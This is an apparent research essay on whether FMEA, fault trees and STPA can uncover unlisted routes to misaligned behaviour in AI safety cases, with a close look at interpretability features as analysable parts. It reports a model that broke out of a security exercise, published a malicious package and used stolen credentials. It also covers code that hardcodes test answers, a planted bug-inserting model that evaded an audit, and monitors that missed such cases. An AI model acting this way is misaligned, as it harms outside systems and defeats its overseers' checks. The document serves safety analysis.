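# Using fault trees, FMEA and STPA to find missing routes to misaligned AI behaviour

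## Alignment arguments, their subclaims and the search for missing routes

Hazard enumeration is any set procedure for listing the ways a system could cause harm. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other industries use it to help show that a system is safe, since a safety argument can only cover dangers that someone has thought of. Developers of advanced AI now make safety arguments too, and part of each argument concerns alignment, which is whether a model pursues what its developers intend. They usually split the claim that a model is aligned well enough for some use into smaller claims and gather evidence for each. If the model could come to misbehave in a way that none of the smaller claims covers, they could all be true and the conclusion still false. Three procedures from older industries might help find such gaps: failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), fault trees, and System-Theoretic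 Process Analysis (STPA). However, their inventors designed them with missiles and aircraft in mind, not systems that learn.

### How a model acquires its behaviour

A language model is a program whose output depends on a very large number of adjustable numbers, its weights. At the start of training these are more or less random and the output is gibberish. Training improves them by gradient descent. The developer chooses a measure of error, the loss L, which is low when outputs are good. For each weight w, calculus gives the direction in which a tiny change would lower the loss, and the training program moves the weight a small step that way:

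w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η sets the step size. The program repeats this adjustment over an enormous number of examples. At first the model only predicts text. Later it attempts tasks that a grader scores, and the same kind of adjustment raises the score.

Developers choose the examples and the scoring, and many also write down how they would like the model to act, but nobody writes down the dispositions that result, meaning lasting tendencies to act in a certain way under certain conditions. Training produces a set of weights that scores well, and the dispositions come with it. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk assessment of the company's model Claude Mythos Preview, gives the example of a model that earns credit when its code passes a test. The model may learn to write the expected answers straight into the code, and may then do the same for real users. Someone reading the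 training data could spot that problem. Anthropic notes that other dispositions can come from data in which each item looks harmless but the collection as a whole is lopsided, and reading the items one by one would not reveal those.

Misaligned behaviour is conduct that comes from a model pursuing something other than what its developers intended. It need not be secret or clever. Scheming is a narrower category, in which the model covertly pursues unintended goals while appearing to comply. In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) count a system as scheming only if its objectives differ from the intended ones, it actively conceals them, and it carries out multi-step plans to achieve them. A model that openly cheats on its tests meets at most the first condition.

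### Safety cases and a running example

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. AI researchers borrowed the idea from safety-critical industries, and one widely used definition, by Buhl and colleagues, goes back to a 2007 Ministry of Defence text. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that alignment researchers have kept the name and the basic idea but are moving away from the practice. Safety-critical industries use safety cases to deal with hazards throughout a system's life, but according to the paper, alignment researchers rarely do.

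The splitting of a top claim about a model's alignment into parts that someone can check is an alignment decomposition, and the parts are subclaims. Take a developer who sets a coding agent, a model that writes and runs code on its own over many steps, to work on the company's internal software. The developer's top claim is that in this use the agent will not do serious harm through misaligned behaviour. Three subclaims support it:

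- Subclaim A: training left the agent with no goals that conflict with the developer's.
- Subclaim B: if the agent did have such goals, tests before deployment would reveal them.
- Subclaim C: if A and B were both false, oversight (monitoring, limits on access, human review) would stop the harm.

The example is invented, but its parts come from real sources. Balesni and colleagues discuss all three kinds of argument, and their worked example is an agent that builds training datasets for other models inside an AI company. In 2024 they considered arguments like A and B too immature to be the main basis of a safety case. They thought such arguments could only support a case based on the model's inability to do harm or on control measures. Anthropic, whose staff use Mythos Preview heavily for coding, considers separately how likely the model is to attempt something harmful and how likely an attempt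 is to succeed. A and B address the first question, and C addresses the second. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, has numbered claims in much the same order, starting with what to expect from training and experience with prior models and then moving to the alignment assessment.

For a conflicting goal to do harm in the running example, all three subclaims have to fail. That gives a chain of conditional probabilities, similar to one that Balesni and colleagues use for scheming:

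P(harm from a conflicting goal) ≤ P(A false) × P(B false, given A false) × P(C false, given A and B false)

If each of the three factors is one in ten (a made-up figure), the risk is at most one in a thousand, which looks good for three fairly unreliable safeguards.

### What a missing branch is

The chain bounds only the risk of harm from a conflicting goal, whereas the top claim was about every kind of misaligned behaviour. A route is any causal path that ends in misaligned behaviour, and a missing branch is a route that no subclaim in the decomposition covers. If a missing branch leads to serious harm with a probability of one in fifty, the total risk is about 21 in a thousand, while the developer believes it is one in a thousand. Making A, B and C ten times more certain would barely change the total.

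Something close to this has happened. In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, on four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve hidden text from a target machine. It was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The model went online, found a disposable email provider, registered an account on PyPI (the public repository for most Python software) and published a malicious package there. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security vendor's database.

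Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to conceal anything, but it still judged the behaviour misaligned because the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way favoured continuing and was willing to risk harm to finish. When researchers re-ran parts of the episode with stronger signs that the environment was real, the model acknowledged more readily that it might be doing real damage, but mostly continued until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's pre-release tests had never included a security exercise that combined mixed signals about what was real with the lack of a solution inside the permitted bounds.

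Suppose the coding agent in the running example has the same disposition. While doing an ordinary job, such as repairing a failed software release, it finds that it lacks a permission and takes an employee's login to get round this. The agent's goal is to repair the release, which the developer also wants, so A holds. Tests for conflicting goals correctly find none, so B holds. C concerns what oversight would do if A and B were false, so it does not apply here. The harm therefore occurs without contradicting any part of the argument.

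"Finish the task whatever it costs" could legitimately be read as a conflicting goal itself, which would mean A was false all along. But on that reading, A claims that training left the agent with no disposition that would produce misaligned behaviour. This nearly restates the top claim, and evidence that the agent has no hidden aims does little to support it. In practice, a model can have such a disposition without hidden aims. In its April report, Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had no significant coherent misaligned goals, but also recorded "reckless excessive measures" on difficult tasks, mostly in early versions of the model. The report also covered harm that arises as a side effect of a misaligned action, so Anthropic's own argument was less exposed to this problem than the running example is. Anthropic knew of the tendency but had not foreseen the situation that would bring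 it out in so severe a form.

Some oversight would have caught the break-in anyway. Anthropic later found that its new live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, catch such behaviour reliably. Another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. A safeguard meant for one route may therefore work on another, but the developer has to check. Much of the evidence for a subclaim like C comes from exercises like those Balesni and colleagues describe, in which a red team (people who play the attacker) prompts or fine-tunes the agent to carry out planned attacks. Good results in these exercises are weak evidence that oversight would catch an agent whose reasoning contains no plot to detect.

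A false subclaim can be backed up by another part of the argument, but nobody has the job of backing up a branch that is missing from it. To test its methods, Anthropic trained a model to start planting bugs in code only after it had worked across several sessions with the same memory file. The alignment audit did not find this behaviour. In the running example, that would be a serious failure of B, but C backs up B, and in Anthropic's trial monitoring did detect the bug-planting.

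In a carefully written safety case, the place to look for missing routes is the warrant, which states why the subclaims together are enough. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes an example case for a coding agent at a robotics company. It has three main subclaims: the agent lacks the ability to scheme, physical controls on the robot would prevent harm, and code oversight would catch dangerous code. Together they are supposed to bring the probability of harm below 1 in 40,000, a figure that the example says needs more justification. Lower down, the case divides situational awareness (a model's grasp of its own circumstances) into three components, and the warrant is labelled as an assumption that these are complete for the purpose. The label shows reviewers what to challenge, but they still need to search for missing components.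 Anthropic likewise works from six pathways to harm that it believes are "sufficiently representative" of the risks in question. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports a gap that is visible in the wording alone. The top claim ruled out severe harm from any kind of misaligned model, but the argument under it dealt only with scheming.

### Finding a route, estimating it, preventing it

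*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) follows the standard division of risk management into stages, which include identifying a risk, then working out its likelihood and consequences, and later reducing it. The break-in shows how different these stages can be, though they are easy to confuse.

Finding that route in advance would have meant writing down something like "the agent meets an obstacle, explains away the signs that its surroundings are real, and presses on". Anthropic later tried to estimate how likely this behaviour was by running models in a simulated replica of the exercise. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%, though the company is cautious about how far these results carry over to the real world. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have occurred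 if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. People isolate networks without having this particular route in mind, so prevention would not have required identifying the route or estimating its likelihood.

Estimates of total risk depend on finding the routes, because a route that nobody has listed is counted as zero. Ziosi and colleagues cite the American aviation standard, under which failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. A probability that low is meaningful only if the list of such failures is close to complete, and the same is true of the 1 in 40,000 figure.

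### Three methods and where each looks for harm

FMEA developed from reliability work for the US military in the late 1940s, and aerospace firms and carmakers later adopted it. The analyst lists a system's parts and the ways each can fail, then traces the effects of each failure through to the whole system.

To build a fault tree, an analyst starts from a single harmful event and works back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. H. A. Watson of Bell Telephone Laboratories devised the method in the early 1960s to study the launch controls of the Minuteman missile, and the nuclear power industry used it heavily in the 1970s.

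Nancy Leveson developed STPA, the newest of the three methods, at MIT in the 2000s out of work on aerospace and defence systems. Analysts use it to find harmful control decisions, including those made while every part works as designed. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) explores its use on advanced AI.

Each method has an accident model, an assumption about what causes accidents. In FMEA, harm begins when a part stops performing its function. In a fault tree, it begins with events that are enough, alone or in combination, to cause the accident. In STPA, it begins in a control loop, when the person or system directing a process gives a wrong command or fails to give a needed one. The accident model determines where the analyst looks, and so which possible causes can be listed. Ziosi and colleagues warn that the complexity and general-purpose nature of advanced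 AI can strain methods made for bounded, deterministic systems.

The break-in had two ingredients, and the second seems harder to trace to any of these places. The first was the open network connection, an ordinary fault: something that should have isolated the exercise did not, and any of the three methods ought to find that. The second was the model's learned disposition to explain away evidence and carry on. Nothing in Mythos 5 had broken in the sense that a valve breaks, and when Anthropic searched its training data for the origin of the biased reasoning, it could not identify a single root cause. An analyst might still be able to record such a disposition as a component failure, an event in a tree, or a flaw in the loop between the developer and the model. Whether that can be done before the harm occurs may depend on the method.

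## FMEA: listing how each part can fail

FMEA starts from a list of parts, so what it can find in a trained model depends on what an analyst is able to put on the list. An ordinary machine shows how the procedure works. Take a factory tank that a pump fills with acid, with a valve that stops the flow when the tank is full. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, set out the standard steps, which for this invented tank go as follows:

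1. List the items. An item can be a component, such as the pump or the valve, or a step in a process.
2. State each item's function. The valve has to close when the acid reaches the two-metre mark and reopen when the level drops.
3. List the failure modes. The valve can stay open at two metres, close too early, close only partly, or fail to reopen.
4. Trace the effect of each failure mode on the whole system and rate its severity from 1 to 10. If the valve stays open, acid overflows onto the factory floor: severity 9.
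5. Find the cause and rate how likely it is to occur. Corrosion can jam the valve, but regular servicing makes this uncommon: occurrence 3.
6. Find the controls that would reveal the failure and rate detection, with 10 for the failures that are hardest to catch. A jammed valve looks just like a healthy one while the tank is filling: detection 8.
7. Rank the failure modes and deal with the worst ones.

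### The risk priority number

The traditional way to rank is to multiply the three ratings into a risk priority number (RPN):

RPN = severity × occurrence × detection = 9 × 3 × 8 = 216

The highest possible score is 1,000. The standard objection to multiplying the ratings is that they are ordinal, meaning they rank failures without measuring the distance between them. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but multiplying treats it as twice as bad, which nobody has established.

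This can change the ranking. Suppose a leaking pump seal has severity 5, occurrence 7 and detection 6, so it scores 210, just below the valve. If the scale's writers had numbered that occurrence level 8 instead of 7, the levels could have stayed in the same order, but the seal would score 240 and rank above the valve. Multiplying also lets a high rating on one scale make up for a low one on another. A nuisance with severity 3, occurrence 9 and detection 8 scores 216, the same as the acid spill. The joint handbook of the American and German car industries dropped the RPN in 2019 because of its mathematical problems, according to Reliamag's *How to Perform FMEA*. Engineers who follow the handbook look up the three ratings in an "Action Priority" table instead.

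For AI systems, the individual ratings are doubtful even before they are multiplied. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 30 people who assess the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. One researcher said there was often no way to know whether a future harm was 10% or 90% likely. Some engineers now use language models to draft FMEAs of ordinary machines. A review, *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), lists inconsistent ratings among the drawbacks.

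Better ratings would improve the ranking, but neither rating system would add a failure mode that nobody wrote down in step 3. Only the first four steps therefore matter for finding missing branches.

### What FMEA requires of a part

Those steps work only if a part meets four conditions. The analyst must be able to identify the part before the analysis begins. The part must have a stated function. The analyst must be able to tell whether it is working or has failed, and must be able to trace the effects of its failure while assuming that the other parts work normally.

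The valve meets all four. It appears on the engineering drawing and has a part number. Its function is to close at two metres. A technician can trip the level sensor and watch whether the valve closes, so even a fault that nobody would notice in daily use has a definite test. If the valve jams open while the pump runs normally, the acid keeps rising and the tank overflows.

A language model as a whole is easy to pick out because it is a file of weights that the developer can name and copy. Picking out parts inside it is much harder. One research scientist told Rismani and colleagues that a large model's functions often sit in distributed representations, so that "the boundaries are not there anymore". Features and circuits, internal structures that interpretability researchers try to identify, might serve as parts. The analyst can also treat the entire model as a single part, but it still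 has to meet the other three conditions.

The next difficulty is stating a part's function. SAE International's engineering standard, *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)*, applies to any product, process or software. However, *Technical risk analysis of software-based functionalities* (2025), from the German car industry's association, VDA, warns that the latest version of FMEA has methodological limitations for software. The VDA document, which includes AI models in its scope, also requires describing the software's functions and assigning them to elements of its architecture before any risk analysis.

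For the coding agent in the running example, the function might be "do the software tasks that staff assign, in the way the developer intends". What counts as a failure depends almost entirely on the last six words, and nobody can specify them as fully as "close at two metres". Developers publish long descriptions of how their models should act, but these cover so much that "fails to act as described" means little more than "behaves badly". Some of the people Rismani and colleagues interviewed raised a related worry when they asked how FMEA would work for a system with no defined application, or with many.

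A part can also fail while appearing to work. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) describes fifteen ways in which applications built on language models go wrong, several of which produce no error signal. For example, when early instructions drop out of the limited stretch of text that a model can take in, it carries on as though they had never existed. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) planted errors in documents that an AI agent had to process for a financial audit. Over 220 runs, their monitors could not tell the cases with planted errors from the clean ones. The system was early in its development, and the researchers think defects in how its stages fitted together hid the difference. The monitors might do better on a more mature system.

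Those errors at least have a known right answer, but misaligned behaviour can come from the same trait that makes a model useful. A coding agent that keeps trying when it meets an obstacle is usually working well, and it would pass any test of whether it finishes its tasks. The same persistence becomes dangerous when the only way left to finish is to use an employee's login. To list this as a failure, the analyst needs to know where persistence should stop, which is again the problem of stating the function.

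The condition about effects is also a problem. The Mythos 5 break-in required both an open connection and a reckless model, and either alone would probably have done little harm. An analyst who assesses each fault as if everything else were fine could rate both as minor. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) recounts a similar criticism of part-by-part methods when applied to complex software in general.

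### FMEAs of AI products and pipelines

FMEA is still rare in AI. In *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, Gutfraind and Bier (2025) list its close relative FMECA among methods that are uncommon or entirely new in the field. FMECA adds an analysis of how critical each failure is. Most people who have tried FMEA on AI chose items outside the trained model or treated the model as a single item.

The case study by Rismani and colleagues did both. The product was a text-to-image demo, which artists use to make pictures from written prompts, and the team carried out three separate FMEAs:

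- In the first, the items were six filtering steps that prepare the training data.
- In the second, they were three models inside the product: one that filters prompts, one that generates images and one that filters the results.
- In the third, they were steps in a film-maker's workflow.

The researchers did the analysis themselves, after workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight people who develop or evaluate such models. The lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each of the three FMEAs, which listed 22, 14 and 11 failure modes respectively.

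The procedure worked best on the data filters. For each filter, the researchers considered how it could lose its function, perform it only partly, overdo it, or do something unintended. They found a failure that they had not seen widely discussed. A filter meant to remove non-English text could also remove new English words, or words that particular social groups use, and the resulting model might then serve artists from those groups badly. The filter's function was narrow enough that the researchers could identify this failure without anyone having seen it happen. The image generator's function was to produce 16 images per prompt, and its failures included taking too long. The team didn't need to know how the generator worked inside, which made the analysis practical, but they could examine what it had learned only through its output.

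Li and Chignell (2022), in *FMEA-AI*, propose a version of FMEA for analysts inside companies who want to assess fairness. The items are components of an AI system, and the analyst rates how likely and how severe each failure would be for named groups of users. Li and Chignell define fairness as the proportional satisfaction of people's claims, so that an analyst can recognise unfairness as a failure. Their method gives a separate risk for each failure mode, whereas other impact assessments give one overall level for the whole system.

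Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues note in *Introducing The ML FMEA* (2025) that Salay and colleagues applied FMEA to a classification model in 2019, with a case study from automated driving. The method suits a classifier better than a language model. A classifier's function is to give each input the right label, so labelling a pedestrian as road is a failure however well the model does otherwise.

Schmitt and colleagues, of the self-driving vehicle company Torc Robotics and the testing firm TÜV Rheinland, applied FMEA to the process that produces a model rather than to the model itself. Their items are eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback after deployment. They filled in failure modes and remedies for each step themselves, as a template for development teams to adapt. Under "Train Model" they list overfitting or underfitting (learning the examples too closely or not closely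 enough), choosing the wrong algorithm, and poor parameter settings.

All of these are ways for a model to learn badly. A model that learns to cheat on its tests has learned well by the measure that training uses, so this failure would not appear in this step. The template's nearest entry, two steps later, is a warning against relying on a single metric. The questions that worked on the data filters don't identify the failure either. If training loses its function, the model learns nothing; if it works only partly, the model learns poorly; if it overdoes things, the model overfits. If training does something unintended, the model acquires a tendency that nobody asked for, but the question doesn't indicate which one.

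In 2025 the method still lacked a worked demonstration. *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) has since illustrated it with autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots. The paper also adds a step for constructing "ground truth or reward signals", so the list of possible failures now has a place for a badly designed score.

Boston and colleagues adapted FMEA's severity ratings for language-model agents but did not use FMEA to list failures in advance. Instead, they rated the findings of monitors that watched the audit agent at work. Fixed rules sent 10,210 less serious findings to automatic tracking and 243 critical ones to human investigators. This saves reviewers a lot of time, and the monitors found a defect in the system's integration that was present in every run. But the ratings apply only to failures that a monitor has already flagged, so they cannot reveal a failure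 that nobody thought to monitor.

### A four-row FMEA of the coding agent

An analyst could apply FMEA to the coding agent in the same way as Schmitt and colleagues apply it to a vehicle's model, with pipeline steps as the items. Four steps are enough for an illustration, and the entries and ratings here are invented. "Reward signal" means the scores a grader gives the agent's work during training.

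| Item | Function | Failure mode | Effect | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Show the agent how to do the company's software work | Nearly every example ends in a finished task; hardly any show an agent stopping to ask | Agent behaves badly when it meets an obstacle | Severity unknown |
| Reward signal | Score code by whether it does the job | Full marks for any code that passes the test | Agent writes the expected answers into its code, for real users too | 6 × 5 × 6 = 180 |
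| Evaluation | Reveal misaligned behaviour before release | No test blocks the agent's task and leaves a forbidden way round | Agent behaves badly in use, and nobody expects it | Severity unknown |
| Release decision | Hold the agent back unless the evidence is good enough | A manager approves it before the results are complete | Agent behaves badly in use | Severity unknown |

Only the reward-signal row identifies a specific misaligned behaviour. The reward signal has a narrow function, and "gives marks to work that does not deserve them" is an obvious way for it to fail. The effect follows because training strengthens whatever scores well. The row also suggests a remedy, such as extra tests the agent cannot see.

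Faked test results also expose a weakness in the developer's argument. Like the borrowed login, they need no conflicting goal, so subclaims A and B could both be true while the agent hands over broken code. This is a modest success for FMEA, because an analyst who knew nothing of Anthropic's example could have found this route by asking how a grader might go wrong.

The analyst can fill in only part of the training-data row. Asking what is missing from the data is a good way to discover that it is lopsided, but filling in the effect requires predicting what a model will learn from it. The model might learn to use other people's logins, to retry a failed command forever, or nothing harmful at all. Severity could be anywhere from 1 to 10, so the row has no usable RPN. Hindsight does not necessarily help either, as Anthropic's inconclusive search of the Mythos 5 training data showed.

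Failures of evaluation and of the release decision let an existing disposition through rather than creating one, so an analyst can write only "the agent behaves badly" in the effect column. These rows are still useful because they list ways safeguards can fail, and subclaim B depends on the evaluation. The failure mode in the evaluation row resembles the gap that Anthropic found in its own tests. But to write that entry, an analyst must already have thought of an agent that is blocked and tempted. Otherwise, they would write only that the tests miss a situation that matters, which is true of every set of tests.

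Suppose all four items perform the functions listed for them. The grader's function is to score code by whether it does the job. In training, the agent repairs a failed release with a borrowed login, the repair works, and the grader correctly gives it full marks. This strengthens the disposition behind the missing branch, even though no item has failed. The analyst could expose the fault by rewriting the grader's function as "score code by whether it does the job by permitted means", but someone would already need to have the route in mind to make that change.

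Adding the agent itself as a fifth item does not solve this. Its function would be to do its tasks as the developer intends, and its failure mode would be doing something else. That entry covers every possible route to misaligned behaviour because it only negates the top claim of the safety case.

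## Whether a trained neural network has parts that FMEA can list

Treating the whole coding agent as one item gave an FMEA entry too vague to use. An engineer would normally divide such an item into parts, so that "the pump stops pumping" becomes a list of faults in the motor, the seal and the impeller. If a trained network could be divided in the same way, an analyst might find the component behind a reckless disposition and list it before it caused harm. The component would have to meet the same four conditions as the factory valve, on identification, function, testing and effects.

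### Weights, neurons and superposition

Weights are the smallest candidate parts and the easiest to identify, since each has a fixed place in the model's file. But a weight only multiplies one number by another, and it always does so unless the hardware fails, so a model that steals logins consists entirely of working weights, just like one that writes excellent code.

A neuron combines many weighted inputs into a single number. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs, once hoped that each neuron would represent one concept. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues explain in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) that a single neuron can instead respond to several unrelated concepts, so it has no single function that could fail.

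The usual explanation is superposition. Each layer of a model passes on a list of numbers, its activations, for every word or word fragment in the text. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, the list has 768 numbers. The superposition hypothesis is that each concept has a direction, a pattern across all the numbers, and that these directions overlap. This would let the list represent far more concepts than the 768 it could represent if each number stood for one.

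A made-up layer with only two numbers can hold three concepts this way:

cats = (1, 0)  tennis = (−0.5, 0.87)  taxes = (−0.5, −0.87)

We can measure how strongly a concept is present by multiplying the activations by its direction, number by number, and adding up the results. For a text about tennis alone, the activations are (−0.5, 0.87). These score 1 for tennis and −0.5 for each of the other two concepts, so treating negative scores as zero leaves only tennis. For a text about all three, the directions cancel to (0, 0) and every concept scores 0. Superposition therefore works only if few concepts are present at a time. It also explains the confusing neurons, because the first number changes with cats, tennis and taxes alike.

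### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to undo the overlap. It turns the activations x into a longer list f, in which most entries are zero, and then tries to rebuild x from f:

f = σ(W_enc · x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · f + b_dec

The W and b terms are the SAE's own weights, and σ is a function that removes negative values and keeps few entries active. Training minimises

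‖x − x̂‖² + λ · S(f)

The first term is the error in rebuilding the activations. S(f) grows as more entries of f become active, and λ sets the weight given to S(f). Each entry of f is a feature, and the matching column of W_dec is its direction. Researchers work out what a feature represents mainly by reading the texts that activate it most.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together in the data, no method of this kind can reliably separate them without further assumptions. Suppose the coding agent's drive to finish and its disregard for permissions are separate features that are always active together in the data. An SAE would probably merge them, and an analyst might well label the result "persistence".

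### Whether the list of features is complete and stable

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit splits into smaller ones. To test completeness, they inserted features from larger SAEs into smaller ones, using eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and two for Google's Gemma 2 2B. Inserting a feature tended to improve the reconstruction if the smaller SAE lacked it, and to worsen the reconstruction if the smaller SAE already had it in some form, because the same information then counted twice. In the SAE with 1,536 features, 657 had no close counterpart in the SAE half its size, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure".

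To test whether features were atomic, they trained a further SAE on the directions of 49,152 existing features. It approximated each direction using about four of 2,304 simpler components. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into components for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. The approximations captured only 55% of the variation in the directions. Even so, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time when given descriptions of its components. The sparsity penalty encourages compound features because one active "blue square" feature incurs a smaller penalty than "blue" and "square" together.

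A missing feature is worse for hazard enumeration than a compound one, because a compound feature still gets a row in the FMEA. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size of SAE gives a complete set of atomic features, although they studied only two models and no very large SAEs.

It matters less whether a network has only one correct list of parts. Rismani and colleagues used three different lists of items for one text-to-image product without needing to decide which was the true one. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) likewise recommends judging a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention. But if the list changes whenever someone repeats the analysis, a failure that appears on one list may be missing from the next.

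The list of features often changes between training runs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 features on the same part of Llama 3 8B and varied only the random starting weights. Only 30% of the features were shared across runs. Stability also depends heavily on the sparsity setting. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features were stable at a setting of 64, 56% at 128 and almost none at 256.

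*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results. Across 96 SAEs trained on GPT-2, a feature reappeared on average in about 75% of the other runs. Most features came back either nearly every time or hardly ever. Those that hardly ever came back mostly responded to surface details such as word fragments, and removing large numbers of them had little effect on the model's predictions. Together they covered much the same region of activation space in every run, although their individual directions differed. These results are reassuring about the model's everyday work, but less so about a disposition that appears only when the agent is blocked, because a feature for that disposition would also be rarely active and would barely affect average predictions.

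*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) makes the best case for real units. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg assume that each activation is a sum of a few features and that inputs exist for every combination of features. They prove that the set of features is unique in the sense that any smaller set that describes the activations exactly must use at least twice as many features at once for some inputs. They also prove that, under suitable conditions, SAEs of increasing size recover the most common true features first and keep them.

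Tests on two large embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search, fitted the theory fairly well. In SAEs with roughly 4,000 features, about 70% of the features had matches in every larger size up to 131,072. SAEs trained on different data sets shared between 26% and 59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for an older statistical method. Some broad features that disappeared in medium-sized SAEs returned in larger ones. If the theory also holds for models that write text, larger SAEs should fill many of the gaps that Leask and colleagues found. However, rare features are the last to appear as SAEs grow, which is a problem for hazard enumeration. An analyst could train the SAE on unusual situations, but would first have to think of them.

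### Circuits and components of the weights

A disposition probably involves many features at once, so a circuit (a set of connected components that carries out a task) might be a more natural part to list. But several circuits can reproduce the same behaviour equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports small networks in which more than one circuit reproduced the behaviour perfectly and each circuit had more than one valid interpretation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds structurally different circuits doing the same job in language models with up to 1.4 billion weights.

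Something similar happens with small groups of neurons. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave three small models questions that take two steps to answer, such as a riddle that leads from *The Lion King* through Simba to Scar. Yavuz then copied the activity of 12 neurons from a simpler question, whose answer is Simba, into the two-step one. This made the model favour the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while copying 12 random neurons never did. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12, and in 17 of the 28 cases two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. An analyst who listed the 12 neurons as one part would have drawn its boundary in the wrong place. Yavuz also cites earlier findings that later layers can compensate when researchers disable an earlier one. A fault that looks harmless on its own may therefore be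 serious if the compensation also fails.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) divides up the weights instead of the activations. Its method writes each table of weights as a sum of very simple tables, called subcomponents, and trains them so that only a few matter for any one input. Removing any combination of the others, wholly or partly, should not change the output much. Training includes an adversarial search for combinations that break this rule.

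When applied to a four-layer model with 67 million weights, the method found about 10,000 active subcomponents, of which about 205 mattered for each word or word fragment. Many had recognisable roles; one responded to the word "it". The method did not use more subcomponents when it was allowed more, so it avoids the endless splitting that can occur in SAEs.

Completeness is still a problem. With every subcomponent switched on, the rebuilt model matched the original's performance at 82% of the way through training. When the researchers masked the supposedly unimportant subcomponents, it matched the original at only 8% to 27% of the way through, depending on the masking method. A long enough adversarial search also found combinations of "unimportant" subcomponents whose removal severely degraded the output. Runs with different random starts produced only moderately similar results, and Bushnaq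 and colleagues doubt that a network has a single true set of mechanisms.

The candidates compare as follows on FMEA's four conditions:

| Candidate part | Identifiable beforehand | Stated function | Clear whether it works | Effects traceable separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | Yes | Only to multiply | Yes, it always works | Rarely informative |
| Neuron | Yes | No, and it may have several roles | No | Partly, by switching it off |
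| SAE feature | Partly: lists vary and have gaps | No | Only against a label someone adds later | Partly, by strengthening or weakening it |
| Circuit | Partly: several may fit | Only the task a researcher chose to study | Only on that task | Partly: other parts may compensate |
| Weight subcomponent | Partly, in small models so far | No | Only against a label someone adds later | Partly, by removing it |
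| Whole model | Yes | Yes, but too vague | Often not | Yes |

### Persona features and persona vectors

Features do best on the last condition, because researchers can change one direction and observe the effect, and some have done this to study misalignment. In emergent misalignment, a model that developers fine-tune (train further) on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, starts to behave badly in general. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause inside OpenAI's GPT-4o, using an SAE with 2.1 million features. They compared activations before and after the bad fine-tuning and kept the 1,000 features whose activations had risen most. Then they steered the original model with each feature by adding a multiple of its direction to the activations. Ten features stood out as controlling misalignment most strongly.

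The strongest feature, named "toxic persona", responds to the speech of morally questionable characters. Adding it to the normal model produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed such answers. The change in its activity also separated all the misaligned models in the comparison from all the aligned ones. However, steering with it led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm feature could produce factual errors. No single feature matched the full mix of bad behaviour in any fine-tuned model.

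*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four openly available models. Steering an aligned model with a single feature made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned, and steering could also bring misaligned models almost back to normal.

Both studies started from a known bad behaviour. Wang and colleagues already had prompts that elicited it and a grader that recognised it, and they describe their case as relatively straightforward. An FMEA would have to pick the dangerous features out of the 2.1 million without that help. At a minute each, reviewing them would take one person about 17 years of full-time work. A language model could do it much faster, but some of the labels would have given it little reason to suspect danger. One of the ten features responds to first-person narrative and another to miscellaneous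 fiction.

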